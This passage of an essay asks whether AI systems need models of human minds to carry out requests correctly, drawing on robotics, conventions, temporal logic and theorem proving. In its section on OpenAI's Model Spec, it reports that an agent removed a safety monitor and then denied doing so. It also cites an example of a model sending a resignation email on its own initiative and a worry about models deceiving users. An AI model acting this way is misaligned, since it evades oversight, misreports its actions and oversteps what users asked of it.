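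Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They say it is unclear how anyone could specify the desired behaviour in a complex domain, and only that behaviour, without modelling people. Because explicit objectives leave things out, researchers have moved towards indirect instructions that let the machine work out the rest. Nobody knows how to automate that step without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant say that avoiding human models requires turning useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't depend on people, and that only people or other systems that don't model people could do this.

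The premises are generalisations, however, and each has exceptions. In some domains, which can be called closed, the rules settle everything that matters. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can learn to play superbly without modelling what its opponent or owner wants. Theorem proving is another example. A simpler one is a locked cabinet that releases the key matching a typed hook number, since the number fully specifies the request.

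Closed domains may not cover enough of what people want done. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how solving a task such as theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would lead to a better future, and they have no ready answer. A domain can also look closed when it isn't. The hook number identifies the key to bring, but if a robot arm has to fetch it, the glass on the shelf matters again. The most useful evidence would be how often the requests people actually make in a given setting are ambiguous, which tests that select difficult requests cannot measure.

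Even in an open domain, people can settle the details beforehand. If a household agrees that "the red key" means the one on hook 3, the robot can bring the right key without knowing why anyone wants it. A defender of the argument could correctly reply that the agreement contains knowledge of what requesters want. But the people who made the agreement have that knowledge, and the argument holds only if the machine must have it too.

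A more serious weakness of agreements is that people have to foresee what will matter. In the comments on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, suggests replacing the list with a general instruction to avoid affecting things needlessly and to report any large effects the machine expects, so that the user can check them. He thinks such a machine could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano sees little hope of defining harm without predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky admits that a naive version of the instruction would go badly wrong, because the machine might reorganise the whole universe to minimise its impact.

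It would help to know how many requests, including those from newcomers and in unusual circumstances, fall under rules that people settled beforehand, and whether a general rule about side effects prevents damage that nobody thought to list.

People can also correct a machine's interpretation after it has heard the request, which casts doubt on the claim that only a mind model can supply the knowledge in time. If the robot points at a key before picking it up, the requester can say "no, the other one". Arbital counts such exchanges among the main advantages of a genie, provided that the machine recognises the request as ambiguous, since a machine that confidently misreads a request will not ask.

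Christiano objects that always asking people takes too much human effort. People would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, and they might need advice from other AI systems, which would ask questions of their own. He proposes a machine that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would have said. He thinks it would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if a machine that always asked would have failed too.

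Yudkowsky (2015) accepts this only as long as nothing goes wrong, and doubts that the predictions would be reliable when they mattered most. In his example, a person can see into ten barrels and a machine can't. The person looks into nine barrels of red balls and says "red" each time. Given what it has observed, the machine reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but this is an obvious mistake to the person, who can see that the barrel holds white balls.

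He also worries about remarks that are rare but important. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of instructions. Over 100 independent rounds, a real person would raise it at least once about 63% of the time. A machine that always acted on the most likely response would never predict the objection, although each of its predictions would be reasonable. A machine that sampled responses according to their estimated probabilities would do better, but only if its estimate of the 1% chance was accurate.

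Whether correction can replace prediction therefore depends on how often people notice that the system has misread a request before it does harm, how much of their time this takes, and how serious the mistakes are. Taking the wrong key is less serious than breaking a vase, because the key can be put back.

A machine without a mind model needs only one of these ways to avoid failure on any particular task. Even if it has none, the argument shows only that it will fail, and a machine with a mind model may fail too.

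### The case for better mind models

Some researchers want machines to model minds better because people specify tasks badly. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help to "file my tax return". The user might want an adviser, a completed form or an explanation of how filing works, and a language model would be more helpful if it could infer which. But the model might also infer from a user's complaints about their boss that they want to resign, and send the resignation email itself. Street adds that a model sensitive to what users know and feel could also deceive or manipulate them, which is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry.

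A research proposal from 2026 applies the idea to training. In the usual method, people choose between two answers and the training process records only which one they preferred. The proposal would treat each choice as evidence of what the person believes and wants, so developers would have less to spell out. People may never be able to list all their values, and a system that understood why they preferred an answer might cope better with cases nobody had listed. The proposal acknowledges that attackers could use the same ability. It suggests that recognising hostile intent may be easier than keeping up a deception, and calls for experiments to test this.

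### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI has also chosen to rely on intent. On 29 October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and faithfulness to human intent is now the document's foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone intends. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) already gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

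OpenAI's updated Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users did not foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz reports that the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, try to cover every reading of an ambiguous one, and check with the user when they might not endorse the request on reflection. He likes this discussion but complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

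On the five-level scale, OpenAI is asking for at least level 3, because a model has to represent what someone currently believes to predict how they would react to a fact they have overlooked. Yet OpenAI also tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. Christiano's machine would do something close to that whenever it acted on a predicted answer. OpenAI is trying to prevent misuse of knowledge about people by restricting how the model uses it, whereas a ban would try to keep the model from having it.

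The rule works only if training can make models follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook. A week before the revision, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Hiding activity from overseers is one of the behaviours Kumar and Garrabrant feared, though the incident doesn't show that the agent had worked out what its overseers would believe.

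## Names, defaults and vocabularies agreed in advance

The simplest kind of fixed convention is a name for an object. If a household agrees that "the red key" means the key on hook 3, its robot can look the phrase up in a list. Defaults cover what the requester leaves out. The robot might put whatever it fetches on the hall table unless someone says otherwise, or reuse the last colour when a request for a block doesn't give one. A restricted vocabulary limits what requesters may say, so that each permitted phrase has one meaning. Requests with conditions about order or timing also need a grammar, which formal languages such as temporal logic provide.

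### How a signal gets its meaning

The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in 1969 as solutions to a kind of game. Suppose a requester needs the shed key half the time and the cupboard key the other half, and can ring a bell once or twice. The robot hears the bell but can't see which key the requester needs, and they succeed if it brings the right one. The requester could ring once for the shed and twice for the cupboard, do the reverse, always ring once, or always ring twice. The robot also has four possible rules for which key to bring after one ring or two. Of the 16 combinations, two always produce the right key, two always produce the wrong one, and the other twelve are right half the time.

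Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. They are equally good, and a single ring has no natural connection with sheds, so the choice between them is arbitrary. But once the requester and the robot both follow one, neither can improve matters by changing alone. The robot then needs only a two-row table. It doesn't have to work out why the requester rang, so it can stay at level 0, with no representation of the requester.

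Lewis's own explanation of why people follow conventions is much more demanding. As the psychologist Dale Barr (2004) describes it in *Establishing conventional communication systems*, each person follows the convention because they expect others to follow it, expect others to expect this of them, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge, and a machine that needed it would be working at level 4.

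Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, studied how players could learn a signalling system by trial and error instead. In the key example, the requester would have a jar for each key, holding one ticket marked "one ring" and one marked "two rings". The robot would have a jar for each number of rings, holding a ticket for each key. Each draws a ticket at random to decide what to do, then puts it back, adding a copy if the right key arrived. Choices that work early on therefore become more likely. In 2009 Skyrms and three colleagues proved that, with two equally common keys, this process leads to a signalling system with probability 1. With three or more keys, it can get stuck on a code in which one signal stands for two keys.

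Barr simulated populations of agents, each with a private code linking four meanings to four signals. In each round, the agents talked in pairs and learned only whether the listener had got the right meaning. They strengthened links that worked and weakened links that failed. They did not represent what other agents believed, or even that they belonged to a community. Populations of 10,000 still settled on a single code after 178 rounds on average, by which time each agent could have met at most 2% of the others.

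This depended on how the agents learned. In a preliminary search, only 28% of the learning rates Barr tried produced agreement even once in ten runs, and the main results use the best of these rates. Under a cruder rule, agents kept their code after a success and sometimes swapped two signals after a failure. With this rule, populations of 1,000 never agreed when agents mixed freely, but 85% of populations agreed when each agent dealt mostly with about nine neighbours. Populations that failed to agree formed local dialects. Barr also notes that human languages are open-ended, unlike a code with four signals, and that people may still use what they know about their community.

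Robot designers can install a code, so they don't need one to emerge. The useful result for them is that a machine can learn and follow a convention without modeling anyone's mind, provided it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Moore (2012), in *Imitation and conventional communication*, argues similarly that infants could learn linguistic conventions by imitation, and that accounts like Lewis's overstate what such learning requires.

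### Naming the objects

In *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation*, Nishikawa, Aoyama and colleagues at Sony (2023) measured how much names help a robot. They asked 15 volunteers to write one instruction for each of 20 simulated tabletop scenes, telling a robot to pick up an object and place it somewhere. Each scene had six to eight household objects. Although the researchers told the volunteers that the target had to be uniquely identifiable, an experienced annotator found 51 of the 300 instructions (17%) ambiguous. In 31, several objects fitted the description, such as "bottle" when there was more than one bottle. In 24, the description was wrong, such as "shiba dog" for a toy cat. A few had both faults.

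People who were trying to be clear about a handful of objects on a table were ambiguous roughly one time in six. People who aren't trying to be clear might do worse, though at home they could also point at the object they mean.

The experimenters then named the objects. For each object, the robot stored a name, such as "Maru chan", and four pictures taken from different angles. The experimenters replaced the volunteers' descriptions with these names and ran the instructions again. The table shows how many instructions the robot completed.

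| Instructions | Without names | With names |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous (51) | 16 (31.4%) | 32 (62.7%) |
| Unambiguous (249) | 155 (62.2%) | 177 (71.1%) |
| All (300) | 171 (57.0%) | 209 (69.7%) |

Names doubled the success rate on the ambiguous instructions, but 22 of the 38 extra successes came from instructions that were already unambiguous. Names also helped because the robot's software could pick a name out of a sentence more reliably than a long description, and could then match the object against stored pictures.

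Many of the failures had causes other than ambiguity. Without names, the robot failed on 94 instructions that the annotator considered clear. With names, it still failed on 91 of the 300, although a name leaves little doubt about which object the requester means. In one case the software did not recognise "Toothbrush needs to be inside Sara" as an instruction to move anything. For the ambiguous instructions, it extracted the right phrases in 38 of 51 cases both with and without names. The improvement came at the next step, locating the object in the image, which succeeded in 14 cases without names and 32 with them.

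The experimenters inserted the names, so the volunteers never had to learn or remember them. The result is closer to what names could achieve if everybody used them correctly. Users with dozens of named objects would forget some, but a robot that always used the names might help them remember. Nishikawa and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to adopt the words a robot uses. The system also did worse outside the simulator. A real arm learned the name in 19 of 20 trials but carried out the request in only nine, partly because the software had trained on simulated scenes.

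Names also cover only the objects that someone has introduced, so requests for a new spare key remain ambiguous until somebody names it. Because the Sony system recognises objects by their appearance, it would also struggle to distinguish two identical keys, even if they had different names. Numbered hooks would solve that problem as long as people hang the keys back in the right places. If they don't, "the key on hook 3" would be clear but refer to the wrong key.

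### Air traffic control

Air traffic control shows how well a vocabulary can work when its users are trained and check each message. A controller might tell a pilot to contact the next control centre on radio frequency 125.46. The pilot then gives a readback, repeating the important part, "twenty-five forty-six", with the aircraft's call sign, and the controller listens for mistakes.

In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) examined ten hours of recordings from the Kansas City control centre. Controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions, and pilots read back nine of them wrongly, or 0.77%, almost the same as the 0.76% in a similar study from 1993. Eight of the nine errors were in radio frequencies. Controllers corrected seven errors and missed two, or about one in every 585 instructions,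 though two cases are too few for a precise estimate. Pilots asked for repeats 28 times, equal to 2.4% of the instructions.

These figures measure whether the message got through, not whether it was the right message. If a controller gives the wrong frequency and the pilot repeats it accurately, the readback counts as correct. Lennertz and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of reported incidents at the same centre, in which 14% of losses of radio contact came from controllers giving the wrong frequency. Similarly, a robot that repeated "hook 3" would not catch the requester's mistake unless hearing it made the requester notice.

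Pilots and controllers can compare an instruction with its readback without knowing anything about minds, but they do have such knowledge and may use it. The Flight Safety Foundation (1997) reported on a federal analysis of nine hours of communications at three approach control facilities. The analysis found at least one communication error in 40% of 2,500 elements of controllers' speech, and suggested that controllers often leave out key words. The 40% isn't directly comparable with the 0.77%, because it comes from different facilities and counts a different kind of error. Still, if trained professionals leave out words this often and are rarely misunderstood, the listeners are probably filling in the gaps. A robot with a strict list of phrases would have to reject the shortened versions unless somebody added them to the list. Members of a household, with no training and no supervisor, would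 probably depart further from the agreed phrases.

### Robots that depend on the wording

Many newer robots run on a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Their designers intend them to accept ordinary language, but small changes in wording can greatly affect whether they complete a task. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, report that one such system turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

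In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) tested this with three systems in 864 simulated runs, using 12 goals, eight starting positions and three wordings. One wording told the robot to move a mustard bottle so that the bottle was to the right of a raisin box. Another told it to move the bottle so that the box was to the left of the bottle, which is the same arrangement. Averaged over all the goals, the systems succeeded 12.2 percentage points more often when the instruction said where the moved object should be relative to the other object, rather than the reverse. For the mustard bottle, they succeeded in 20 of 24 runs with the first wording and 2 of 24 with the second.

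No wording was best for every goal. One system never got a cube behind a bowl when the instruction described the cube as behind the bowl, but it succeeded in seven of eight runs when the instruction described the bowl as in front of the cube. That result may be less impressive than it looks, because the robot moved the bowl instead in at least one of those seven runs, and runs were scored only on how the objects were arranged. When Abbas and colleagues tested another system's language component on text alone with the less successful wording, it made six mistakes. Each time it reversed the relation, for instance by taking the instruction to mean that the bottle should be on the left.

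The same weakness appears in other tests. According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), systems that succeed on 97–99% of a benchmark's standard instructions drop to 46–76% when the instructions are paraphrased. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes this to overfitting, meaning the systems learned the wording of their training instructions too closely.

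These requests are unambiguous, but training has in effect given each system a vocabulary that nobody wrote down, and users can discover it only by trial and error. This is a good reason to fix the wording in advance and test every phrase. Watts and Cui automated something similar. They scored many phrasings of a few training tasks, had a language model turn the results into ten to twenty rules for rephrasing, and used those rules to rewrite each new instruction once before the robot acted on it. One system's success rate on tasks it had trained on rose from 93.6% to 97.8%. Such rules describe the robot's quirks and need not refer to the requester's purposes, so they could be used under a ban on mind models, though the language model that drafted them probably could not. Someone would also have to repeat the tests whenever the robot's software changed, since the new version might respond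 to different phrases.

### Partners with different conventions

The clearest experiments on mismatched conventions use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, with cards numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use a token from a limited supply to give a hint, which names a colour or number and points out all the partner's matching cards. Three wrongly played cards end the game. Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal content, such as "play this card now".

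In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents by having each play with copies of itself. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same training method. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". The same thing would happen if a requester rang once for the shed key and the robot took one ring to mean the cupboard key. Either code would work if both used it, but with mismatched codes the robot does worse than if it guessed.

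Their remedy, other-play, relabels the colours at random for each player during training, so that a code tied to a particular colour stops working. They illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Choosing at random among the nine gives an expected score of 1/9, or about 0.11, so both players should pull the 0.9 lever. By the same logic, a household that expects visitors should identify its keys by something anyone can see, such as a printed tag, rather than by a private nickname.

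Other-play raised the average score with unfamiliar agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 with a leading agent trained only with copies of itself. They still lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 85% with the self-trained agent.

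An agent can also do without conventions, as agents do after the first level of training described in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). In three-player games, these agents coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than other-play agents did. But an agent that takes hints literally misses whatever else human partners convey with them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari looked for this extra meaning in 425 online games between people (*The Convention Gap*, 2026). For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail if hints carried only their literal content. If a player's card could be any of eight remaining cards, and three of those would fit on the stacks, the chance of failure is 5/8. The average predicted failure rate was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of plays failed. The gap suggests that partners conveyed more than the literal content of their hints, but it doesn't measure how much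 more.

The difference was smaller in a separate set of games where people played with AI partners, with a predicted rate of 39.1% and an actual rate of 22.7%. On cards that no hint had pointed to, people with AI partners failed 84.3% of the time, which was worse than the literal prediction of 72.2%. Human pairs failed on only 22.3% of such cards. A plausible explanation is that people read meaning into hints that their AI partners had not intended.

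It is unclear how much of the human advantage comes from convention. The online players belong to a community that publishes its conventions, which suggests that a lot of it does, but intent also seems to matter. People's plays failed 14.4% and 17.6% of the time with the two AI partners that chose hints by reasoning about what they wanted the person to do, and 34.4% of the time with the third, which did not reason about intent. This favours mind models, although Fukushima and colleagues caution that only an experiment removing the reasoning about intent could show that it caused the difference.

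Written conventions are easier to share than habits. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) gave language models the rules of Hanabi and a written set of human conventions in their prompts. Language models may also start with more in common. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that pairs of different models scored between what each model scored with a copy of itself, without the collapse seen between separately trained agents. This could be because the models learned from much the same human text.

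A robot that has learned nothing from human text would need the list, and so would its visitors. A guest who asks for "the red key" will get the wrong one if their own household uses that name for the key on a different hook. The robot will find exactly one entry for the phrase, so it will have no reason to ask which key the guest means.

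## Formal specifications

A formal specification states the task in a language with published rules for forming statements and working out what each one means. A household's private names, by contrast, mean something only to the people who agreed on them, which is why a guest can get the wrong key. A program can apply the published rules to any statement and any record of events, and it will get the same result whoever wrote the statement and whatever they had in mind, so the machine can stay at level 0.

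### A household task in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, introduce its use in robotics. Linear temporal logic, a widely used member of the family, starts from propositions, which are simple statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "the robot is in the lab". It combines them with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time:

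- F p ("eventually") means that p is true now or at some later moment.
- G p ("always") means that p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U q ("until") means that q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

Let "tray" stand for "key 2 is in the tray" and "glass" for "the glass on the shelf is upright". The task of fetching the key without knocking over the glass is then (F tray) and (G glass), where F means "at some point" and G means "at all times". Planning software can search for a plan that makes this formula true, and the plan will work if the software's model of the robot and the room is accurate.

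The table compares this formula with two slips. Both are grammatical, and the software would accept them just as readily.

| Formula | What it requires | What it lets the robot do |
|---|---|---|
| (F tray) and (G glass) | The key reaches the tray at some point, and the glass never falls. | Take the key out of the tray again |
| (F tray) and glass | The key reaches the tray at some point, and the glass is upright at the start. | Knock the glass over on the way |
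| F (tray and glass) | At some moment, the key is in the tray and the glass is upright. | Knock the glass over, stand it up again and then deliver the key |

Even the first formula isn't quite right, since most requesters would want the key to stay in the tray. The formula for that is F G tray, which means that from some moment on the key is always there.

Experts make such slips too. Tumova and her co-authors write a formula for a robot that should, among other things, avoid an epoxy floor, and they write that requirement as "not G epoxy". By their definitions, this means only that the robot is not always on the epoxy, so a robot that crossed the floor every day would satisfy it. The requirement should be written "G not epoxy".

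A formula also covers only what its author thought to include. Nothing in these formulas, for example, protects the mug next to the glass. Someone also has to connect each proposition to the robot's sensors, such as by deciding how far the glass can tilt before it counts as fallen, and everyone has to agree which key is key 2.

A formula is unambiguous to the machine. The risk is now that the person writes the wrong formula, or cannot tell whether a formula is right, and the robot precisely carries out the wrong task.

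### Writing the wrong formula

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students in a logic course and researchers who had used linear temporal logic before. The idea came from a talk two researchers attended, in which a roboticist made a mistake while explaining the logic and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The table shows the share of survey answers that were wrong.

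| Group | English into logic | Logic into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", as in the second formula for the key. "Until" also caused mistakes. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". A child who never does the homework and never eats a cookie has arguably followed the English rule, but the formula requires the homework to get done. About half of the 57 students missed this requirement when reading "until". Others think the condition before "until" must stop being true when the condition after it becomes true, so the child would have to eat a cookie as soon as the homework is finished.

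Some researchers also assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. Suppose a robot has to ring a bell exactly once, and someone writes "eventually the bell rings, and after that it never rings again". The robot could ring it five times and still satisfy the formula, because the bell never rings after the fifth time. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

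These error rates probably overstate how often working engineers get formulas wrong. For the later surveys, the researchers chose questions that had revealed the most misconceptions in an earlier survey, and respondents were not supposed to test their formulas with software. Some mistakes also came from ambiguous English in the questions. One question said "Blue will turn on", by which the researchers meant that the blue light is on now or later. Some students reasonably took it to mean that the light must start off, and wrote a correct formula for that.

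*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, found the same problem with other questions, in more than 3,000 responses. Students who had studied the logic got 21–25% of the formulas they wrote wrong, and novices got 63–66% wrong. Experts at a research symposium on a version of the logic for finite sequences got 34% wrong. The groups answered different questions, so these figures don't show that the experts were worse than the students.

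### Checking someone else's formula

People in Greenman's surveys made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them, so a requester who can't write a formula might still be able to check one. But working out everything a formula allows is harder than reading it correctly. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this harder skill with 62 people, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical thresholds.

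The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each participant learned the rules and the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 specifications, each paired with a starting position. There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
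- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorers earned a further $25, so they had a reason to try. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33%, and approving every specification would have given about 50%, because half of them were valid.

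Participants tended to approve specifications, even those that let blue lose, which they misjudged more often than not. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question was whether any permitted plan could lose. Someone checking the formula (F tray) and glass could make the same mistake by picturing only a robot that delivers the key neatly. This tendency is a serious weakness in a safety check, where rejecting bad specifications matters most.

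People who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.28. However, the 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong.

The experiment also presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Longer and more deeply nested specifications tended to be slightly harder, but the effect wasn't significant.

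The participants were all new to this particular task. People who check specifications for a living might do better with practice, and might take more care if they could injure someone or lose their job by making a mistake. Still, the result casts doubt on the common claim that people can interpret temporal logic specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone except its own authors. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, and showing them examples of what the robot might do.

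### Translating plain language into logic

A requester could instead speak normally and let software write the formula. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two leading language models and their own much smaller translator, which can run on a robot. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The table shows the error rates.

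| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions to visit places and handle objects | 9.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with nested conditions about colours | 26.0% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Fetching a key is logically closer to the rover commands than to the nested sentences, so the lower figures may be the better guide for a household. But the rover commands were easier than real requests in one respect. The test's makers started from formulas and had a language model paraphrase them, so each command had a definite meaning before it had its final wording. People making real requests have no such formula and may not have decided on all the details. Schön and colleagues say that instructions written by people are scarce.

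The logical structure of a request affects how accurately models translate it into a formula more than its length does, according to Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They tested models from earlier in 2026 on 5,900 sentences, each paired with a formula. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69% right when the sentences used placeholders such as "prop_1", but 48% in a version about a robot moving between coloured regions. Having to turn words into the right propositions adds errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found the same with older models, which often used propositions that didn't match the ones provided.

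Translating the English into formulas was the weak step. When the formula was right and the planning software supported it, the software found a controller 97% of the time, and every controller it found satisfied the formula. The wording of the English also contributed to the errors. After human reviewers rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, the models' average success rates rose by about ten percentage points.

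A wrong translation can look much like a correct one. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models often reversed the "if-then" in one requirement. The same mistake would turn "if the glass falls, stop" into "if you stop, the glass has fallen". Under the second rule, a robot is allowed to carry on after the glass falls and forbidden to stop while the glass is standing.

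Repeating the translation doesn't reliably reveal such errors. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate each instruction five times. When the translations were consistent, 37.5% were still wrong. They therefore built a filter to withhold doubtful formulas and set it so that, on average, at most 10% of all instructions would result in a wrong formula being accepted. The filter accepted formulas for 34.7% of the instructions, so at the 10% limit, nearly three in ten accepted formulas would still be wrong.

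Reading the instructions more carefully could not have prevented some of these errors, because the benchmark's makers had paired 114 instructions with conflicting formulas. GPT-5.2 had an overall error rate of 48% after seeing twenty examples, while a much older type of model that other researchers had trained for the task had an error rate of about 2%. The older model had probably learned the makers' conventions, which GPT-5.2 had to guess.

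### Whether the translator needs a mind model

A large language model that translates instructions into formal specifications already has knowledge of minds. When an instruction has two readings, the model also scores better on translation tests if it guesses which one the author meant. Putting such a model between the requester and the robot would therefore restore much of what a ban on mind models was meant to remove.

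Schön's small translator, which doesn't generate text, is closer to what a ban would allow. In its simpler form, it answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid, and a fixed rule assembles the answers into a formula. It always produces a grammatical formula and keeps no record of who is asking. It has 421 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models, but it probably also learned language from text that people wrote. It can't express tasks that its questions don't cover, and it can't ask the user what they meant.

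In structured English, the requester uses a small set of sentence patterns, and software converts each pattern into logic by rule. The conversion doesn't require a model of the requester's mind, but structured English has the same drawbacks as any restricted vocabulary.

Engineers could also separate the two kinds of knowledge. A language model would write the formula, and a much more capable planner that knows only about the physical world would receive only the formula. That would keep the planner free of mind models, but the language model could still misread the request or put something harmful in the formula. People would have to catch this, and the participants in Siu's experiment were bad at it. Bayat's system uses fixed rules to turn the formula back into English for the user to confirm, so at least the check doesn't rely on a second language model.

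### Theorem proving

Formal specification should work most easily in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step. The statement completely determines what counts as a proof, so an AI system can prove it without knowing who posed the problem or why. The task also has no physical surroundings that the requester might forget to protect.

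The proof checker Lean would reject a faulty argument, which is an advantage over proofs in ordinary prose, which may be wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that, in a sweep of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Google DeepMind judged only 6.5% of 200 AI-written solutions "meaningfully correct". However, Lean would still accept a sound proof of the wrong statement.

Mathematicians call such a statement a misformalisation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind, distinguishes three causes. The formal version may misstate a clear problem, the original problem may leave out a detail, or the original wording may not be what its author intended. All three can happen with the keys. An engineer can leave out a G, the requester can fail to mention the glass, or the requester can ask for the cupboard key when they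 need the shed key.

Erdős problem 507 concerns the area of the smallest triangle formed by three distinct points from a set. The Lean version allowed negative areas and let the same point count more than once. According to *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, proofs of that version do not establish the intended result.

The mistake in the Lean statement of problem 124 turned out to be harmless. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved the statement by itself. Nguyễn (2025) shared the proof on a forum for Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first needed to confirm that the statement was correct. The statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

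The wording of problem 728 on a website of Erdős's problems was vague, and Erdős had died in 1996, so nobody could ask him what he meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that an early solution settled one reading, but it wasn't clear that this was the intended one. A later proof by Aristotle, in January 2026, led to general agreement that AI had solved the problem. Lean had checked that proof, but people had to decide which reading of the problem it should address.

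The available figures give only a rough idea of how common such cases are. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misformalisations, equal to about 4% of the statements in the collection, but this counts only the errors found so far. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that a person reviewed all 44 conjectures about whole-number sequences that one AI system had resolved and found no misformalisations. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and these conjectures are relatively easy to state correctly because they involve little besides whole numbers and simple operations.

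Adamczewski expects that the full set of 492 conjectures includes some misformalisations, and that these are easier to resolve than the correct ones. If so, faulty statements will make up a larger share of the statements AI systems prove than of the statements people write. Formal Conjectures reports that inspecting the results of automated provers "primarily reveals misformalizations". A robot's planner could have the same tendency. If the quickest way to satisfy a formula is one the formula's author forgot to forbid, a planner that looks for quick solutions will find it.

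Mathematicians use this tendency to test new statements. Before accepting a statement, they run provers on it and treat a surprisingly easy proof or disproof as a sign that something is wrong. More than a third of the collection consists of simple supporting statements, most of which check that definitions behave as expected. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics also review every contribution.

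This preparation helps when a major result arrives. In 2026, formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known algebra problem. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes. In both cases, the questions were fixed before anyone had the answer, so nobody could adjust them to suit the proof.

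Household requests rarely get this much attention. An engineer could use simulation to look for plans that satisfy the formula for the keys but break the glass. This would be worthwhile for a task the robot repeats every day, but few people would do it for a single errand. Mathematicians can correct a faulty statement and try again, but the robot may break the glass before anyone notices the error in its formula.

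## Demonstrations

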